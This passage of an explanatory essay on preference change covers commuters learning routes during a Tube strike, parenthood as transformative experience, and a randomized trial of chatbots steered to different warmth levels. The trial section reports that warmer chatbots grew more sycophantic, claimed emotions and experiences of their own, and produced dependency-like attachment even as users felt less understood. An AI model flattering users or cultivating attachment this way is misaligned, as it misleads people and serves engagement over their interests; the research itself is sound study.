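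Economists usually model this kind of learning as *Bayesian updating*. A person gives each possibility a probability, then revises it according to how well that possibility predicted what she observed.

Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 32 minutes, and she has never tried the alternative. From the map, she thinks the alternative has a 25 per cent chance of taking 26 minutes and a 75 per cent chance of taking 38. Her expected time on it is 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 38 = 35 minutes, so she prefers her usual route.

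Then the strike closes her station and she has to take the other route. Trains are crowded and irregular that day, so one trip can't settle the question. Suppose a fast route would still get her to work in under 35 minutes nine times in ten, but a slow one only one time in ten. She arrives in under 35 minutes. By Bayes' rule,

P(fast, given a quick trip) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

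Her expected time on the new route is now 0.75 × 26 + 0.25 × 38 = 29 minutes, three fewer than on the old one, so she keeps using the new route when her station reopens. She still wants to get to work sooner, as she did before the strike. Only her beliefs, *p*, have changed, as Carla's did, and unlike the fox, she has evidence for her new belief.

If the trip had taken longer, the probability of a fast route would have dropped below 4 per cent and she would have gone back to her old route, as most commuters did. She would still have learned something, but no one could tell that from her travel record.

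It is odd that she needed a strike to find this out. By her own estimate, she would lose 3 minutes on average by running an equally informative trial on an ordinary day. The trial has a 30 per cent chance of going well, in which case she expects to save 3 minutes on every later trip. The average saving is therefore 0.9 minutes a trip, so she would recover the lost time within four trips. Larcom and colleagues make a similar calculation for the real commuters. If they had been searching for routes in the best way, a one-day trial of the most promising untried route would have had to cost each of them more than £380 in time and trouble. The researchers find that implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. However, the figure assumes that commuters knew how much they stood to gain. The researchers acknowledge that commuters may have been too pessimistic about other routes, in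 which case keeping to their usual route was sensible given what they believed.

### Habit, switching costs and taste

The researchers doubt that two days on a new route were enough to form a habit, because psychological studies suggest it takes much longer. They also describe a commuter who always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf before the strike and used Elverson Road station during it. Afterwards this person alternated between the two for a while before settling on Elverson Road, which looks much more like comparison than habit. Habit may even have hidden some of the learning, since a few of the commuters who returned to their old route might have done so automatically, despite having found a better one.

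The effort of switching back can't explain much either, because the old route needed no new ticket and no planning. The effort of the initial switch is a more serious alternative explanation. *Striking Evidence* (Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp, 2023) includes it in a model of German rail passengers who have never taken an intercity bus. Such a passenger has to guess how good the bus is, and her first trip takes some one-off effort, such as looking up timetables. A rail strike can correct her guess, but it can also just make her put in that effort, after which the bus is worth taking even if it is only as good as she expected. After the rail strikes of autumn 2014, bus ticket sales on affected routes stayed 8 per cent higher, which is compatible with either explanation.

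The Underground map is a diagram, and distances on it have a correlation of only 0.22 with real ones. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet plenty of people take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues measured how much the map distorts distances around each station, and found that affected commuters were more likely to abandon their usual journey where the distortion was greater. This pattern is clear when "affected" means that a station closed, but inconsistent under the other definitions. The map also doesn't show how fast each line is, and commuters on slower lines seemed more likely to switch, though this is clear under only some definitions.

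Search costs are higher where a map is misleading, because good routes are harder to find, but there is no obvious reason why habits or tastes would vary with the map's errors. A commuter who finds a route only because a strike made her look for one has still learned that it exists, and search costs would explain why she hadn't learned it earlier.

A change of taste is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The researchers quote a man who walked from Liverpool Street during the strike, found it a refreshing change from the Circle line and thought he might switch for good. The best evidence against taste as the general explanation is that, among commuters whose journey times changed a lot during the strike, those whose journeys became shorter were the most likely to stay away from their old route. That makes much more sense if they had wanted to save time all along than if they had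 simply begun to enjoy variety. But card records can't show whether the walker acquired a taste for walking or found out that he had always preferred it to a crowded train.

### Finding out what one likes

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people may learn their own tastes only through experience. On this view, the walker already liked walking before the strike and learned this about himself, much as other commuters learned about trains. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) formalizes this idea. In its theory, a person learns something about her tastes from every choice whose value is uncertain, so she may accept a less pleasant day now to choose better later. Researchers disagree about whether all preference change is learning of this kind.

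Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested how much people would learn this way. They gave 646 people online a budget to spend over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and nine fictional fruits, which all cost the same. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but participants saw only a guess, which could be wrong by as much as 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying a fruit once revealed its true value. Each fruit was on sale in only a quarter or a half of the rounds. Participants earned a dollar for every thousand points.

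Participants reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds. Then they tried fewer new fruits and their choices settled, although most had not learned every fruit's value. They were more likely to leave a fruit untried if it was rare, if the first guess of its value was low, or if it was sold alongside something attractive. Participants with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also left more fruits untried.

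Participants' remaining mistakes were mostly underestimates, because they had no chance to correct them. If a participant guesses that a fruit is worth 75 and it is really worth 55, she buys it, is disappointed and corrects her belief. If she guesses 55 and it is really worth 75, she buys bread instead and never finds out. Over the rounds, participants therefore came to undervalue the fruits they hadn't tried. They could have bought these fruits, but didn't because of their low opinion of them. An observer could still mistake this for sour grapes, since in both cases people have too low an opinion of things they don't have.

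The experiment tests how people explore when they have to learn by trying. It can't show that real tastes work the same way, because the researchers fixed the values in advance and paid people to learn them, but it does give a reason to be wary of stable choices. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, showing that choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what the person would like best. Before the strike, a commuter who had taken the second-best route for years would have looked as sure of her preference as anyone.

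### When a new choice lasts for other reasons

The London records end eight days after service resumed, so some switchers may have returned to their old routes later. Even a change that lasts for years need not come from learning. Ketter, Morris and Yu, in *A new equilibrium*, compared office workers in three Australian states that had long COVID-19 lockdowns with similar workers elsewhere. Through 2023, those from the locked-down states still worked from home 43 per cent more, or about half a day a week. The researchers attribute this to employers having given up office space and employees having moved away from city centres and fitted out home offices. A worker who has moved two hours from her office has a good reason to work from home even if she learned nothing from lockdown.

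She may also have learned something. Workers surveyed for *The Impact of COVID-19 on Workers' Expectations and Preferences for Remote Work* (Chen, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reported that the pandemic had made them keener on remote work, and the change was strongly correlated with how much they had been exposed to it. That fits learning, but it also fits a new taste for working at home.

The length of the constraint matters too. Larcom and colleagues give another example of a constraint that led to a discovery. The British took to port in the early eighteenth century, when the Royal Navy's blockade of French harbours cut off their usual wine. Drinkers may have learned that port was good, but unless the blockade was very short, they also had time to acquire a taste for it or to decide that French wine had never been worth the money. If the London stations had stayed shut permanently, a commuter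 who had learned that her new route was better would have looked just like one who had talked herself out of wanting the old one.

Before the strike, the commuters who later switched preferred a worse route because they knew too little about a better one. That preference was uninformed but not adaptive, because the better route had been open all along. For the women who stopped wanting a school because their village had none, the preference can be both adaptive and uninformed, since they have never experienced school. The commuters could make an informed comparison because they already knew their usual route and learned about the alternative during the strike. A woman who has never been to school can't make that comparison, because she can't learn what school is like by going without it.

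## Becoming a parent: changes of taste that information does not explain

The London commuters could go back to their old route after two days on a new one, but nobody can try out parenthood that way. Having a child may also change what a person wants, whereas the commuters wanted a quick journey both before and after the strike.

The usual advice to prospective parents is to imagine life with and without a child and choose whichever seems better. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way. She compares a prospective parent to Mary in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves, and until then she can't tell whether she will find it blissful or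 frightening. Looking after a niece teaches people about nappies and bottles, but Paul thinks it is too unlike having a child of one's own to be much of a guide.

Paul's conclusion seems too strong. Someone who has never been to prison can be fairly sure they would dislike it, and other parents can give them a rough idea of how good and how bad parenthood gets. Paul has answered a similar objection by saying that a word like "delicious" doesn't convey how intense an experience is. That is a good reason to treat such estimates as rough, but not to dismiss them.

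Paul's distinction between two kinds of transformation is more widely useful. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her deeply, for example by replacing her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both, and Paul thinks that for most people a first child is another. An epistemic transformation is a kind of learning, so it belongs with *p*, while a personal transformation can change *u*.

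### Discovery or change

Suppose a woman who never wanted children has one by accident, and a year later wouldn't trade her life for any other. She may have discovered that parenthood gives her something she always wanted, or she may have come to care about something that didn't matter to her before.

Good evidence about short answers would distinguish Carla, who had learned something, from David, whose taste had changed. No such test is possible for parenthood, because the only way to get the information is to have a child, which may also change the taste. The mother can't run the test on herself either, because she would have to use her old values to judge the life she now knows, and she may no longer have those values.

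Asking the mother for her reasons might help a little. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if none of the person's other preferences justifies it, and note that people who have to keep justifying what they want eventually reach something they just like. If her reasons lead back to company, which she always wanted, she has probably learned that a child provides it. If they stop at this particular child's happiness, she probably cares about something new. But she might also invent a link to her old values because it makes a better story.

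According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth. They want to know whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could have taught them. Even if nearly all of them do, that feeling might not show that they did learn it, because a change of taste may also feel like a discovery.

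Satisfaction ratings don't establish whether a parent prefers her new life. In the research that Paul reviewed, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives, on average, by many measures. People who had never had children were about as satisfied as people whose children had grown up and left. The findings were mixed, and one 2013 study found that fathers were more satisfied than childless men but mothers were not more satisfied than childless women. A mother could rate her life lower than before and still refuse to go back, whereas the dialysis patients were in good spirits but would have given up years of life to be rid of their condition.

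### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker would say the mother's tastes need not have changed. In their theory, people use goods and activities, along with time and skill, to produce the things they ultimately want, such as musical enjoyment. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each later hour is more rewarding and she listens more, even though she values musical enjoyment no more than before.

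Parenthood might work in the same way. Suppose a man wants only closeness to other people. An hour with his friends gives him 3 units of it, and an hour with a baby he has just met gives him 1. After he has looked after the baby for a year, an hour with her gives him 5. He now prefers her company to his friends'. Experience has changed how much closeness he gets from an hour with her, but each unit is worth as much to him as before, so his *u* has not changed.

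The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an example that fits this theory well. Someone prefers rollercoasters to vintage steam trains at twenty and the reverse at ninety. She wants physical pleasure at both ages, but her body has changed. Pettigrew finds it much harder to say what a new parent has wanted all along. He imagines deciding whether to adopt. He sees his close friends often and helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers that life to a parent's. But he knows that if he adopted, he would come to prefer being a parent.

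Pettigrew's character believes that adoption would bring him more closeness, yet he still prefers to remain childless. If closeness were what he wanted all along, that belief should make him want to adopt today, just as a commuter who trusted a report that another route was faster would switch without needing a strike to make her. A defender of fixed tastes could answer that the character cares little about the distant future, or that he dreads the first few months, but these are the kind of ad hoc additions that Strohmaier and Messerli complain about.

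Stigler and Becker defended fixed tastes mainly as a research method, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to taste stops looking for the changes in prices or incomes that might explain it. The method is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the values of Pettigrew's character would change, and he has a practical reason to want to know. The forecast is that he will be glad he adopted either way. If he would be glad because he discovered that parenthood is what he had always wanted, he should probably adopt, but if he would simply start wanting something else, it isn't obvious that he has any reason to adopt now.

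### A ranking that flips while beliefs stay fixed

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, show how a person's preferences can change without any new information. In one of their examples, a businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, a change that new facts alone do not seem to explain. In another, a racist gives up his racism after becoming close to a neighbour of a different race.

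In their model, every option is a point in a space with several dimensions, one for each of its properties. Only some dimensions matter to a person at a given time, and these make up the set *S*. Dietrich and List make two main assumptions. If two options are alike on every dimension in *S*, the person is indifferent between them. And when a further dimension enters *S*, her preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension. (A slightly weaker version of this second assumption is enough.) If her preferences also have no sudden jumps, and at least three dimensions could each sway her on their own, then she ranks options by a simple sum:

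u(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over every dimension j in *S*.

Here xⱼ is option x's position on dimension j, and vⱼ(xⱼ) is the value she gives that position when the dimension matters to her. The values stay the same, and only the membership of *S* changes.

Take an invented woman, Ruth, who is comparing two lives.

| Dimension | Value in a childless life | Value in a parent's life | When it matters to Ruth |
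|---|---|---|---|
| Time with friends | 6 | 2 | before and after |
| Peace and quiet | 4 | 1 | before and after |
| Seeing a child grow up | 0 | 9 | only after |
| **Total before** | **10** | **3** | |
| **Total after** | **10** | **12** | |

Ruth always knew that parents have less time for friends and that they see their children grow up. At first, seeing a child grow up didn't matter to her. When it began to matter, she came to prefer being a parent to being childless, though her beliefs had stayed the same.

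Paul would object that Ruth couldn't have known what it is like to see her own child grow up. A real Ruth probably would learn something, and Dietrich and List can allow for this by assigning probabilities to each option's position in the space. Learning then changes the probabilities, while a change of taste changes *S*. Their example of car buyers separates the two more clearly. Drivers had always known that big SUVs use a lot of fuel, but many switched to small cars once climate change became a political issue. Fuel also became more expensive, though Dietrich and List presume that preferences changed even after accounting for this.

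Dimensions can also drop out of *S*, which is hard to describe as learning. Someone who grows up poor and becomes rich may stop caring about anything to do with poverty without forgetting any of the facts about it.

If a shift of attention lasts for years and decides how Ruth lives, it is very close to what people ordinarily mean by a change in what someone cares about, although a defender of fixed tastes could still say that the values in the table *are* her tastes and haven't changed. Three dimensions also give only eight possible versions of *S*, and so at most eight rankings. Because the values are fixed, a mother who comes to enjoy the noise she used to hate doesn't fit unless the modeller redraws the dimensions.

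The model also leaves open why a dimension starts or stops mattering. Sweetness might drop out of the fox's *S* because he can't reach the grapes. A politician might win an election by getting voters to think about religion instead of taxes. A change in *S* can therefore be adaptive, manipulated or neither.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the term "adaptive preferences" for tastes that drift towards what a person already consumes. A tea drinker, for instance, might come to like tea more and more compared with coffee. She can easily get both, so her preference isn't adaptive in Elster's sense. *Endogenous preferences* discusses von Weizsäcker's work as an attempt to keep judgments about welfare possible when preferences are unstable. This drift can help with such judgments. If the tea drinker chooses to switch to coffee despite her acquired taste for tea, that is good evidence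 that she gains from the switch. Her later fondness for coffee is much weaker evidence, because she would have grown fonder of tea if she had kept drinking it.

### Being glad afterwards

Most people would respect a new mother's changed values and distrust those of a recruit to a closed community that does outsiders no harm, but it is surprisingly hard to find a condition that separates the two cases. The community's leaders keep the recruit away from his friends, choose what he reads and let him sleep very little. A year later he loves the community more than anything else. New mothers also see less of their friends and sleep very little, and they often come to love a child who didn't exist a year earlier.

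Later approval can't distinguish the parent from the recruit, because both are glad about what happened. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a condition of this kind for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. They suggested that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers end up better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt. He comes to love the child, and when he finds out what the government did, he is happy that it did it, just as the recruit might be grateful to his leaders.

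Sunstein now accepts that the condition has limits. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people who face a transformative choice might be happy whichever option they chose. If so, their approval gives no reason to prefer one option to the other.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason even when it is true. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) gives a version of one of Harman's examples, in which a woman called Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about the age of forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. If she conceives now anyway, she will love the child she has and won't wish for the different child she would have had by waiting. She will be glad of her decision even though it was a bad one, because her gladness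 comes from a bond that she would have formed with either child.

Requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it would rule out the government's secret campaign, since Pettigrew's character didn't want to adopt. But it would also rule out the love of a mother who had never wanted children, and it would accept the case of a recruit who joined eagerly. Pettigrew adds a counterexample in which a man values the childless life highly and a parent's life slightly more. If he adopts, he will come to put a low value on his life as a parent and an even lower one on the childless alternative. He would approve of adopting at both times, yet he seems better off childless, with only a slight regret.

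Meta-preferences have a similar problem. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that someone who faces such a decision should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that the answer often changes along with the preferences. His character now prefers to be someone who puts friends first, but as a father he would prefer to be someone who puts his child first. The recruit, too, may want to be as devoted as he is. Endorsement tests like Bruckner's have the same problem, because they must specify when the person has to endorse the preference. An addict can pass if the test requires endorsement while she has the preference, but many happy parents fail if it requires endorsement beforehand.

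### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt, and it proposes a different solution. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may disagree. The self making the decision should act for the whole group, by taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome. Every self normally gets some weight. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, and one whose values now seem morally abhorrent may get none. The deciding self may also give less weight to a future self who seems alien.

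Pettigrew puts numbers on the two adoption cases.

| | Childless life | Parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| **Happy parent:** value now | 12 | 8 |
| value after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| **Unhappy parent:** value now | 120 | 128 |
| value after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter. For the happy parent, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38. Remaining childless is worth 12, because his values never change if he does. The 4 is left out because the self who holds that opinion would exist only if he adopted. He should therefore adopt, although he doesn't currently want to. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining childless.

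These verdicts are sensible, and they improve on asking for approval at both times. But the happy parent's result depends almost entirely on the 128. If *w* is the weight of the future self, adopting wins whenever 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w* > 12, or *w* > 1/30. The calculation also assumes that the 8 and the 128 are on the same scale, although they belong to selves with very different values.

The recruit values his present life at 12 and the community at 8, and a year of isolation and lost sleep would raise the 8 to 128. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, so he should join. Pettigrew would let him ignore a future self with abhorrent values, but this community is harmless. He could give his future self a very small weight because he finds that self alien, but a parent-to-be could do the same. The weighted average takes account of how strongly each self values a life but not how the self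 came to value it, so it favours joining a community whose leaders can produce fanatical devotion.

Pettigrew adds a restriction when someone else causes the change. Some people have never settled how much weight to give their future selves. He thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would choose weights that favour it. Otherwise the government is deciding what its citizens should want, which he considers wrong for the same reason as party propaganda in schools. He objects to letting anyone with so much power over people shape what they live for. He doesn't base this objection on autonomy, since a citizen may well endorse her new aims when she reflects on them.

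### Working towards a value

*The Problem of Self-Creation*, by the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), starts from a dilemma about people who try to change their own values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, but if they aren't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own work.

Callard's answer is that people can work towards a value they only partly understand, which she calls *aspiration*. A student might take a music course because she suspects that symphonies contain something she can't yet hear. She is aspiring if she takes it for the music rather than for a good grade, but she can't yet fully say what her reason is. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning that the student acts on a version of the reason that she knows is defective and expects to grasp it properly later. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers'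 Magazine, contrasts this with theories in which a person makes one big decision and the transformation then unfolds. Becoming a parent can also be aspiration, if someone works for years at becoming a person who loves and looks after a child.

Aspiration explains how a person can actively change their own tastes, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for respecting the result. A mother who became pregnant by accident and fell in love with her baby didn't aspire to anything, and nobody thinks less of her love for that. An eager recruit, on the other hand, may work hard at a devotion he doesn't yet feel. The student has an advantage over him because she can conclude after a year of symphonies that they aren't for her, whereas his leaders will treat any doubt as a sign that he needs to try harder.

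### Secrecy, power and isolation

Colburn's test is whether an influence would still explain the preference once the person knew about it. This comes closer to distinguishing the mother from the recruit. Paul notes that mothers and fathers go through large hormonal changes. A mother can read about these without loving her child any less, while the recruit might find it harder to stay devoted if he read his leaders' instructions for producing that devotion. But he might also decide that the methods were justified because they led him to the truth, much as Pettigrew's adoptive father forgives the government.

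The government's subliminal messages explain the adoptive father's decision to adopt, and they worked only because he didn't notice them. His love for the child comes from looking after her, and he knows that. Other people should respect that love, as they should respect the love of tennis that Breakey's Amy acquired from parents who forced her to play, but the government still had no right to send the messages. Respecting a taste doesn't excuse whoever produced it, whether that is a government, a parent or an AI system.

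Pettigrew's worry about power also applies to the recruit's leaders, who control his life and presumably gain from his devotion. A baby has a great deal of influence over its parents too, but it doesn't plan how to use it. Power can't be the whole explanation, though, because parents have enormous power over what their children come to value, and few people think this discredits every taste acquired at home.

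The recruit's isolation seems to matter more. A mother can usually talk to childless friends, and to parents who regret having children, and still love her child. The recruit never meets anyone who has left. His devotion would deserve more trust if it had lasted while he was free to hear the case against it. It would be too much to require that he also be free to leave as if he had never joined, because a mother can't leave as if she had never had a child.

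## Four weeks with a friendly chatbot: ratings fade while attachment grows

It is hard to tell how becoming a parent or joining a closed community changes what a person wants, partly because nobody can assign people to these experiences at random. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot is much easier. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in two trials with British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the first, 2,026 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and filled in a final survey a month later.

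### Five degrees of warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in friendliness but in as little else as possible. Developers usually give a model written instructions to be warm or formal, but users can undo these by asking for a different manner. In simulated conversations, models with such instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale when the user asked them to be less friendly. The researchers therefore used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that a developer adds to the values a model computes internally while it produces a reply. They trained it on thousands of pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one reserved. Adding the vector makes friendly replies more likely, subtracting it makes reserved ones more likely, and a multiplier, λ, controls the strength of the effect.

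The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, professed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it was formal and impersonal. A check with 297 people confirmed that friendliness rose steadily with λ and that the replies stayed coherent. The model's score on a sycophancy test also rose, from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, though the trials only used values between −1 and 1. People who seemed to respond to warmth may therefore have been responding partly to agreement.

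Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Every week they answered questions about attachment. The main measure was *separation distress*, or how sad they felt that the conversations had ended. They also reported whether they felt understood and whether they relied on the chatbot between sessions. Before and after the month, they completed standard questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing.

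### What faded and what grew

The table compares the two friendly settings with the two reserved ones, in points out of 100.

| | Average lead of the friendly chatbots | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 5.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Likeability | 7.4 | Lead shrank |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Separation distress | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with friendly chatbots |
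| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with friendly chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | 5.8 | Asked only before and after the month |

About half of the change in the first row came from people tiring of the friendly chatbots, and the rest came from rising ratings of the reserved ones. Ratings of how engaging the friendly chatbots were fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the reserved chatbots rose by 0.19. Over the nineteen sessions after the first, that makes a fall of 3.2 points and a rise of 3.6.

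Appeal and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.27.

Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when the conversations ended for good. In the first three weeks, participants knew that the conversations would start again on Monday. The later answers may therefore reflect a bigger loss rather than a stronger bond. Everyone lost their chatbot at the same time, so this can't explain why distress rose faster among users of the friendly chatbots, but that difference was small, about 0.6 points a week for each whole unit of λ.

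Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence beyond self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Of those who had talked to a chatbot for a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent of those who had talked to one once. Since so many said goodbye after a single conversation, many of the goodbyes were probably due to politeness or curiosity. Friendly chatbots didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than reserved ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16 per cent of those people felt worse about it afterwards. Still, people who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress (66 points against 36), so the choice did reflect attachment to some extent.

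A month with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the estimates make a benefit of more than about 0.13 standard deviations unlikely. People felt better just after talking to a friendly chatbot than to a reserved one, but this effect also faded. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

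Other studies are more encouraging about short-term effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, including over a week. It also describes an experiment in which daily texting with a chatbot helped less than texting with a randomly chosen person, although participants had briefly met that person first.

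### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results with a distinction from the study of addiction. *Liking* is the pleasure something gives, and *wanting* is the motivation to get it. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount how they came to separate the two in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Most neuroscientists once believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. But rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain still licked their lips at a sweet taste, though they no longer ate or drank anything by choice. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without seeming to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact in vulnerable people, so that the sight of a drug or a familiar setting sets off an intense urge even if they no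 longer enjoy the drug much.

They put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, and it can even be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. The users insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An urge can therefore conflict with a person's ranking, in the sense of what they would choose on reflection, as it does for the many people with an addiction who sincerely want to quit.

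The trials didn't measure "wanting" in this sense. Their main measure was sadness at losing the chatbot, which fits better with the theory, which Robinson and Berridge argue against, that people keep taking a drug to escape the distress of being without it. The question about future AI company is closer to ordinary, deliberate wanting. Pool et al. (2016), in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*, found that many human studies measured wanting in much the same way as liking, and suspected that both measures often picked up how pleasant people expected something to be. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* adds that people probably work out what they want from how much they liked it before. But if participants had done that here, wanting should have fallen along with liking for the friendly chatbots. Instead, liking fell while something better called "missing" than "wanting"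 rose.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. The two moved in opposite directions in only some people. Both rose for 45 per cent, and both fell for 19 per cent. Another 23 per cent showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation, with liking falling and distress rising. About one more person in every 20 showed this pattern with a friendly chatbot than with a reserved one. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped very slightly counts the same as someone who became thoroughly bored. The pattern also isn't always a bad sign, since, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, excitement fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. They are worried because participants felt *less* understood over time, whereas they would expect that feeling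 to grow in a good relationship.

The separation matters to developers because they can use both ratings and continued use as feedback. First-session ratings would favour the friendly chatbot because its charm was new, and return visits might favour it because people had become attached. The two signals would seem to confirm each other, though the friendly chatbot was no more helpful than the reserved one and had no measurable benefit for anyone's health. The signals can also diverge. Lonelier participants found the chatbots less engaging than other participants did, but expressed more interest in AI company in future, so a company that counted visits might conclude that it was serving them especially well. The trials can't show how large this problem is, because the researchers paid people to come back every day and so couldn't observe who would have returned unpaid.

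### Is it habituation?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people habituated to the friendly chatbots, and their design rules out some other explanations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI users, found the same average satisfaction with ChatGPT, where most users had over 18 months' experience, as with DeepSeek, where most had under six. But dissatisfied ChatGPT users may already have left, and novelty may have raised DeepSeek's scores, so equal scores needn't mean equal satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' trial largely avoids this problem because it assigned chatbots at random and 89 per cent of participants finished.

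Habituation also explains both trends in engagingness. In the formula used earlier for patients, mood depends on the gap between a person's situation and a neutral point that slowly follows it. Suppose people expect a chatbot with a warmth of 5, so their neutral point starts there. A chatbot with a warmth of 8 is then a pleasant surprise of 3 points, and one with a warmth of 2 is a disappointment of 3 points. If the neutral point moves halfway towards the chatbot's actual warmth each week, both gaps shrink to 1.5 points after one week and 0.75 after two. The friendly chatbot's ratings therefore fall and the reserved one's rise, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

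People might instead have *learned* that the friendly chatbot's warmth was hollow, but two results count against this explanation. After a dozen conversations, a user could notice that the chatbot responds to everything she tells it with the same delight, which would explain the faster decline in feeling understood. But users of friendly chatbots still rated them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend than users of reserved chatbots rated theirs, and this gap was stable after the first week. By the end of the month, they were also more inclined to believe that AI can really be conscious, a difference that wasn't there after a single conversation. People who had found the warmth hollow should have moved the other way. Some learning is still possible, since a person can consider someone a friend even after finding out that he doesn't listen.

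A change in how people used the scale is less likely, at least in its simplest form. If four weeks of rating had made everyone stricter, scores for both kinds of chatbot would have fallen, and helpfulness probably would have too. Bored participants might have drifted towards the same middling number every day, which would also make the two groups converge. Helpfulness scores can't rule this out, because the two kinds of chatbot didn't differ in helpfulness to begin with. But careless answering would also have narrowed the gaps between personal and political conversations, and those *widened* over the month, both in how helpful people found the chatbot and in how much they relied on it. It is harder to exclude a subtler change, where someone who has talked only to a reserved chatbot for weeks starts to use "engaging" to mean "engaging for a chatbot".

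A new taste could explain the second half of the convergence. Von Weizsäcker's tea drinker grows fonder of tea by drinking it, and users of the reserved chatbots might similarly have acquired a taste for plain answers. Or they might have made the best of the only chatbot the study gave them, as someone with an adaptive preference would, although they were free to use ChatGPT outside the study. The greater interest in AI company among users of friendly chatbots looks more like a new taste. It appeared only after repeated conversations, and the analysis accounted for people's earlier interest. But they enjoyed the conversations less as the weeks passed, which would be odd if they were acquiring a taste for AI company. They may have learned that confiding in a chatbot is less strange than they had thought.

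Habituation seems the best single explanation for the ratings, but the study could not settle the matter because each participant used only one version and so could not say which they preferred. On the last day, the researchers could have let everyone try both and choose one to keep. Users who had merely got used to the friendly chatbot should still choose it, like Bernard with his long answers, while those who had decided that its warmth was hollow should be more willing to give it up. A month's break would also help distinguish the two groups, since the chatbot's appeal should partly return for the first but not for the second.

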